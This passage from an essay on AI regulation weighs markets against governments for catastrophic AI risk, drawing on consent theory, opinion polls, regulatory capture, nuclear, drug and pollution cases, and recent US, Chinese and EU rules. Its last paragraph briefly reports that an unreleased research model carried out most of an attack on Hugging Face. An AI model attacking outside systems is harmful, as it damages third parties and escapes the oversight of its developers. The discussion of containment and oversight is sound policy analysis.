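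Some libertarians rejected the plan because it charges people for harm they haven't done and gives lawmakers wide discretion over what they owe. Another reader warned that anyone who wants to restrict liberty can invent an externality. For example, someone who believes that God punishes cities for homosexuality could demand payment from gay couples. Others replied that such charges require courts and some agreement on the facts, which exists for pollution and contagious disease. The evidence for AI risk is much better than the evidence for divine punishment, but it isn't yet good enough to set a premium most people would accept.

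### People who want AI sooner

People who would live longer or become richer with AI haven't consented to a delay. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% of Americans agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong regardless of the benefits.

If both developing AI and delaying it need everyone's consent, both are forbidden whenever people disagree, although one of them has to happen. A unanimity rule therefore works only if people have already agreed on a default for such cases, and choosing that default mostly decides the question.

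Many people would choose a default by distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it. A developer whose model causes a catastrophe kills people, while a developer that never builds the model only fails to save the people it could have helped. Patients have no right to make OpenAI invent a cure. But a government that bans a model stops a willing developer from treating a willing patient. This is more than failing to help, just as holding back a swimmer who is trying to rescue a drowning child is more than allowing the child to drown.

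A case from Philippa Foot's "Killing and Letting Die" (1984) fits better. You are driving to save five people from the rising tide, but you can reach them only by running over a man who is trapped on the road. Foot thought you must not run him over, even though five people will die instead of one. Presumably somebody else may stop you too. But we let ambulances speed, because the risk to pedestrians is slight and patients may die if the ambulance is slow. So doing harm does differ from allowing it, but the difference doesn't rule out every small risk to bystanders. The larger the risk, and the easier it is to avoid, the stronger the case for stopping the driver.

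The $5bn precaution takes nothing from the patients, because the developer can still release the model. The patients have a much stronger complaint if the only available precaution is a long delay, but even a stronger complaint doesn't give them a right to endanger everyone else.

### Children and future people

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, so nearly a third of the people at risk couldn't give valid consent even if asked. Parents usually decide for children, within limits. Under American rules for medical research, parents may generally consent to a study that offers their child no direct benefit only if its risk is at most slightly above the ordinary risks of daily life.

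The project in the running example might meet that standard. A 1 in 800,000 chance of death is about what an American aged 5 to 14 faces every three or four days. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is about seven years of that risk, which is far from slight. Parents may accept more risk when a study could benefit the child directly, and a sick child might benefit from AI. But most children are healthy and have longer to live than the adults who would decide for them, so they have less to gain from hurrying and more to lose.

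Future people are harder to fit into any theory based on consent. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. Someone born in 2080 after decades of rapid AI development probably wouldn't have existed if development had been slower. If their life is worth living, they can't complain that the faster policy left them worse off. If AI causes human extinction, no later generation will exist to complain.

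Consent can therefore protect only the people alive now. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion deaths because it also prevents future lives needs another principle, such as counting the welfare of everyone who might live. Pigouvians can add those lives to the expected harm, as Jones did in one version of his model. Libertarians can object strongly to putting living people at risk without their consent, but they have much less to say about the generations that would never exist.

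### Public opinion on the risk

No country has voted on whether to accept the risk, so polls are the nearest thing to evidence of what a majority would choose. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that came unusually close to asking for consent. In the survey, 80% said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

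That last offer is an excellent bet if only life expectancy counts. Someone with 40 years left would lose less than five months on average, even if the catastrophe were sure to kill them, and would gain 20 years. The people who refused may have been thinking of everyone else who would die, or may not have believed in the benefits. Either way, half of the people asked can reject a gamble that, by this kind of calculation, they would rationally accept.

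Support for stopping AI development depends a great deal on which choices pollsters offer:

- In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" until developers prove the technology safe.
- In a Politico poll from September 2026, 48% favoured a pause because AI systems are already advanced enough, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. These figures come from Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report in Chinese by a Russian state outlet.
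- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults, respondents had four choices. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 American adults, also found that most people want to slow AI development but very few want to stop it. They expect medical discoveries and think the country has to compete with China. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". Americans agree most about safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% would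 not.

People outside America and Australia are also at risk. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that in a November survey of 1,800 Russian adults, 59% called fears that AI could escape human control justified and 31% called them exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, while in the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

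None of this shows how much people would give up to reduce the risk. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. A politician who ignores the majority's wishes about AI may therefore lose few votes.

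## Whether governments would do better than markets

Developers don't account for most of the harm they might do to outsiders, which is a market failure. But governments fail too, and if politicians lose few votes over AI, nobody can assume they will regulate it well. The case for intervention therefore depends on whether governments or markets would do less damage in practice.

### Real markets and ideal governments

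The economist Harold Demsetz argued in "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (1969) that economists should compare real arrangements with each other. He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow's view that free markets spend too little on research because inventions are risky and hard to own. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz accused Arrow of taking a "Nirvana approach", which means finding a gap between a real market and an ideal outcome and concluding that the market is inefficient. Economists can still use an ideal as a standard, but only if they judge the government by it as well as the market.

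Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes Demsetz's names for three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages. The "grass greener" fallacy is to assume that a government must do better wherever a market does badly. The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat an unavoidable cost as a failure, as when someone blames a developer for releasing a model before proving it harmless, without asking what the proof would cost. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on people having better motives than they do, for example by assuming that developers don't care about profit or that officials don't care about their careers.

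Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute comes close to the first of these in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that late regulation of social media left a few companies entrenched, and that the market won't correct AI's harms either. Even if he is right about the market, he says little about why officials would do better this time. He does ask for targeted rules on transparency and accountability, which leave officials less room for error.

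Demsetz's warning applies equally to comparing real governments with ideal markets. Anyone who argues that the threat of lawsuits will make AI developers careful has to account for the companies' inability to pay for a catastrophe.

The running example shows that even a bad regulator can be better than none if enough projects are dangerous. Requiring the $5bn precaution on each of 100 projects was worthwhile if at least six were dangerous. Now suppose the regulator also delays every project, at a cost of another $5bn each, and half the precautions it approves don't work. The rule then costs $1tn and prevents $45bn of expected harm for each dangerous project, so it is worthwhile only if at least 23 of the 100 are dangerous, about four times as many as before.

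### Who controls the regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulators might be worse than careless, because "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

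Stigler first asked why an industry would want rules when it could ask for cash. Quotas on oil imports cost American consumers about $5bn a year, and the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5bn in subsidies. But new refiners would have claimed a share of any subsidy, whereas the quotas went to companies already in the business. He concluded that an industry most wants the government to protect it from new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

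He also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. States set higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, roads were good, and railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck serving a single railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

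Voters put up with this because the oil quotas cost each American about $25 a year, too little to make them worth learning about, while each refiner had millions at stake. Mancur Olson described the general problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and Stigler took from him the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise better than scattered consumers (ProMarket, 2021).

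Stigler overstated his case. ProMarket singles out "as a rule" as the worst exaggeration in the article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the main correction his former student Sam Peltzman made fifty years later. Industries usually resist new regulators, as they resisted the environmental and workplace safety agencies of the 1970s, but once a regulator exists, the industry tends to have a large say in how it operates. Even useful rules can then protect big companies. After the financial reforms of 2010, many small American banks closed or merged because they couldn't spread the cost of compliance over enough business.

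Chisholm applies Olson's theory to AI, arguing that safety agencies and advocacy groups are organised while the many people who would benefit from faster innovation are not. He leaves out the developers, who gain the most from faster innovation and are very well organised. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100m to oppose strict AI rules, and Anthropic gave $20m to a group on the other side. The people at risk are widely scattered, and each has little reason to organise, since the precaution in the running example is worth only $11.25 to each of them. Olson's theory therefore predicts that governments will regulate catastrophic risk too little, and that any rules they make will suit the largest developers.

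### Blame for harm and for delay

A regulator can be too cautious without being captured. As Chisholm pointed out, the public blames drug officials for deaths from drugs they approved but not for deaths from delay. In the running example, the project causes 1,000 expected deaths with the precaution. An official who gave a death from approval ten times the weight of a death from refusal would refuse the project even if the model would save 9,000 lives.

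This bias toward caution depends on how often the harm appears. A drug regulator approves dozens of drugs a year, and some of them will hurt somebody while the official responsible is still in the job. An official who lets a developer take a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe will escape blame 999 times out of 1,000. For rare disasters, the same self-interest can make officials too lax, particularly if a powerful industry is complaining about delay. We should therefore expect officials to be overcautious about chatbots that give bad medical advice, but not necessarily about rare catastrophes.

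### Nuclear power

Opponents of AI regulation cite nuclear power more often than any other example. Cochrane blames its decline on vague fears that officials turned into rules. The cost of building American plants did rise, from $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity for those begun in the late 1960s to about nine times as much for those begun ten years later, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

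Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, used records from 107 American plants to study why construction costs rose. The cost more than doubled each time total capacity doubled, whereas most technologies get cheaper as companies build more of them. Repeating a standard design didn't help. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervision, rather than from the plants' materials and labour.

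To isolate the effect of safety rules, the researchers studied the containment building, the part of the plant that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. They traced about 30% of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 directly to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, partly for safety, and the rest mostly from falling productivity. In one survey, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

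The 30% figure is a low estimate of what regulation cost, because constant redesign to satisfy new rules also disorganised the work and lowered morale. It is uncertain for the industry as a whole, since direct spending on the containment building was only 3–4% of a plant's cost. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation alone destroyed nuclear power.

The clearest damage came from changing the rules during construction. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 typically cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long, according to figures that Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*,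 criticise this data set for selective use of evidence and for leaving out interest payments. Adding interest would make the delays look even more expensive.

France also regulated its reactors, and its costs rose much less, according to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. China, Japan and South Korea have built theirs faster than the world median since 1990, though few outsiders have checked what those plants cost. So a country can regulate a dangerous technology without making it unaffordable, but perhaps not if it keeps changing its mind. (None of these studies counts the accidents that the rules prevented, which a full comparison would need.)

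### Drugs and the Fukushima shutdown

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman compared the years before and after the law in "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973). The number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he found little sign that the missing drugs would have been useless. Other things changed in the 1960s, so the law may not explain the whole decline.

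Congress had acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because an official named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug under the older law, which covered only safety. Thalidomide is therefore good evidence for a safety check, but it doesn't support the broader requirement that Congress added.

Regulators can also get faster. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. In "Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA" (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The old delays evidently caused more deaths than they prevented, and changing the agency's budget and incentives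 fixed part of the problem without abolishing the agency.

Japan offers evidence of invisible harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it shut down all its nuclear plants and burned imported fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by up to 38%, depending on the region. In "Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used those regional differences to see whether people who faced higher prices were more likely to die in very cold weather, when they needed heating. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be roughly 4,600.

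A summary from the Cato Institute (2020) concludes that the shutdown has contributed to more deaths than the accident itself, which led to 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. That is probably true, but the shutdown couldn't undo that accident, so the better comparison is with the deaths it could prevent in future accidents. At 1,362 deaths per accident, it would have had to prevent more than three in four years to save lives overall. The risk of a much worse accident could justify the shutdown even if such an accident were less likely, and the prime minister at the time had worried about having to evacuate Tokyo.

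A government could halt all AI development after a bad accident without counting the patients who went without a better drug that AI might have helped develop.

### Lead, sulphur and ozone

Governments have also removed some very large harms that markets had not, such as lead in petrol. Refiners added lead from the 1920s because it made engines run more smoothly, and drivers had little reason to pay extra for a cleaner fuel that mostly benefited other people.

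American limits on lead in petrol took effect in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the new catalytic converters. A national survey that took blood from nearly 10,000 people found that average lead levels fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. In 1985, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to remove about 90% of the remaining lead. It estimated benefits of $7.8bn in 1986, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults, against refining costs of $0.6bn. Without blood pressure, the most doubtful item, the estimated benefits still come to $1.9bn.

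Regulation of leaded gasoline did succeed, but late. A committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban in 1926, and for the next forty years the lead industry paid for most of the research. This fits Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates.

To reduce acid rain, Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990 and let their owners trade the right to emit it. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in "The SO2 Allowance Trading System" (2013) that emissions fell by 36% from 1990 to 2004, while coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Railway deregulation contributed to the fall in emissions, because competition had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

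The cap was a great success, but trading itself may have done less good than its admirers think. "The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program" (2018), by Ron Chan and colleagues, compares actual emissions in 2002 with what would have happened if plants couldn't trade. Trading saved power companies roughly $200m a year but added more than $2bn in health damage, because the price mechanism didn't account for where people lived and emissions moved closer to crowded areas.

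The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Countries signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, and have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals, so governments can sometimes act in time on incomplete evidence. Industry had opposed controls for years, but DuPont, the largest producer, had a chance to sell the replacements.

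These cases are famous because they turned out so well or so badly, but broader counts also disagree. The White House budget office added up agencies' own estimates for major federal rules from 2006 to 2016 and got annual benefits of $219bn to $695bn against costs of $59bn to $88bn. Most of the benefits came from rules on air pollution. In *Government Failure versus Market Failure* (2006), Clifford Winston reviewed academic studies of policies already in force and concluded that government failure may well cost Americans more than the market failures those policies were meant to correct. Agencies have a reason to overstate the value of their own rules, while Winston looked mostly at older economic regulation, the kind Stigler's theory fits best.

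### What the successes had in common

Officials in the successful cases could measure the harm or its cause, deal with a manageable number of companies, and count on a substitute. Only some of these conditions hold for AI.

| | Leaded petrol | Sulphur dioxide | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure the harm? | Yes, in blood | Yes, in chimneys | Yes, in the atmosphere | Break-ins yes, the chance of catastrophe no |
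| How many sources? | A few hundred refineries | 110 power stations at first | A small number of producers | A handful of developers, but many people can copy an openly released model |
| Is there a substitute? | Other fuel additives | Low-sulphur coal, filters | Less harmful chemicals | None for the most capable models, but safer ways to test them |

Having few sources can't be enough for regulation to work, because nuclear power had few sources too. The kind of decision officials had to make was a more important difference. For gasoline, they limited the lead in each gallon and let refiners work out how to remove it. For nuclear plants and new drugs, they had to approve the whole product, often while its design or the rules were changing.

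A containment rule for AI could resemble the lead limit. Officials could require that a model being tested with its safeguards off have no route to the internet, hire people to look for one, and let the developer choose how to block access. A rule that a model must be "safe" before release would be closer to drug approval and would leave officials much more to judge. Measurement remains the weak point, since inspectors can check whether a test environment leaks but not whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe has become 1 in 10,000.

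### Governments that want the technology

Governments want powerful AI for intelligence work, weapons and economic strength, whereas no government wanted more lead in petrol for its own sake. This gives them a conflict of interest that ordinary theories of regulatory capture don't cover.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. It also ran the bomb tests whose fallout drifted over towns in Utah and Nevada. When residents with cancer sued, a judge ruled in favour of ten of them, but an appeals court held in *Allen v. United States* (1987) that the government was immune. A company that had caused the same harm would have found it much harder to avoid liability. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990.

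Governments can share that protection with their suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter argued that its escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor generally isn't liable for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail. An AI developer that builds a model to military specifications might claim the same defence. Congress also capped liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act because it wanted reactors to be built.

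A government may even object to a developer's caution. In February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the move in court. Whether or not the company's limits were right, officials who punish a developer for keeping them are unlikely to be strict about the other risks of its models.

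### Rivals abroad

A government can't tax a foreign developer for the risk it imposes, and may fear that strict rules at home will only help that developer. In the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane called such competition between countries one of the best protections against a government switching a technology off, and said that China wouldn't slow down if America did.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Suppose the American developer in the running example would skip the precaution, causing $100bn of expected harm. A rule makes it take the precaution, but creates a 1 in 5 chance that a foreign developer that skips the precaution will replace it. Expected harm falls to $28bn. If the American developer would have taken the precaution anyway, the rule only helps the rival, and expected harm rises from $10bn to $28bn. If a ban makes it certain that the foreign developer will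 replace the American one, expected harm stays at $100bn and America loses the industry. Competition with China is thus a strong argument against a ban that only America adopts, but a weak one against a rule that makes careless developers take precautions.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem. Cass Sunstein's "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007) discusses American estimates that the United States would have gained about $1.4tn and spent $21bn if it had cut ozone-depleting chemicals on its own, so it had good reason to go first. In the running example, America's share of the benefit is less than the cost of the precaution.

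The calculation changes if the danger is extinction. A precaution that cuts the chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is worth about $2.9tn to Americans alone, and considerably more to China's larger population if each life is valued the same. Each government that believed the estimate would have ample selfish reason to impose the precaution on its own developers. Disagreement about the danger may therefore be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than free riding.

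The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

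Neither side promised to slow down. Trump said the same weekend that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. China has been more willing to control AI at home, where rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But restricting what chatbots may discuss doesn't show that China would give up an advantage over America.

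An incident channel is a modest measure, but it has a precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and later that year they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They didn't ban underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban. Rivals can limit weapons they badly want when each can see what the other is doing, but nobody can yet observe a foreign training run that way.

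### The new rules

Free-market critics would judge existing AI rules by whether the rules require officials to know things they can't know, as Hayek feared, and whether the industry can turn the rules to its own advantage.

The White House accord requires the least from officials. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on September 29 to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The knowledge objection hardly applies, because the companies know their own systems best. The capture objection applies in full, because the companies are policing themselves and face no penalty if they stop. In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, which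 brings back the conflict of interest, since intelligence agencies are among the government's most eager users of AI.

New York's RAISE Act, an enforceable law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Officials don't have to decide in advance what a safe model looks like, and they will learn from the reports. Companies with revenue of $500m or less are exempt from the main duties, so the law does little to keep out small competitors.

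The bill's history fits Peltzman's correction of Stigler rather well. Technology companies opposed it, then had a good deal of influence on the final version. The text that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10m for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the fine to $1m. That is one five-thousandth of the cost of the precaution in the running example, so the fine won't make a developer careful, though the law could make its carelessness public.

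The federal government may also try to block such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers burdensome.

California's SB 813 takes a different approach to the knowledge problem, one that answers Hayek's objection much better than Stigler's. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would let the attorney general license private expert bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who meet them. These bodies could revise standards much faster than a legislature, and competing bodies could try different methods. But certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries caused by their models, so if they can choose who certifies them, they have reason to choose the most lenient body. Banks did much the same before 2008, when they paid agencies to rate mortgage securities and switched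 agencies if they disliked the rating.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide sales, or $1.5bn for a company with sales of $50bn.

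These powers apply to American and Chinese developers that want European customers, so a government with a large market can partly make up for its inability to tax foreigners. Most frontier developers are also less able to capture a regulator in Brussels than one at home, where they employ voters and supply the army. But Europe isn't immune to capture. France and Germany argued for lighter rules in 2023, when they had promising AI companies of their own, and in 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI by more than a year.

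The Commission still needs enough experts to know when to use its powers, and it has to compete for them with companies that pay far more. A mistaken withdrawal would also repeat the Fukushima problem, because Europeans wouldn't see what they had lost. Although the Act is the strongest AI law in the world, it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A research model that OpenAI wasn't selling carried out most of July's attack on Hugging Face, so lawyers could argue for years over whether the Act applied to it.
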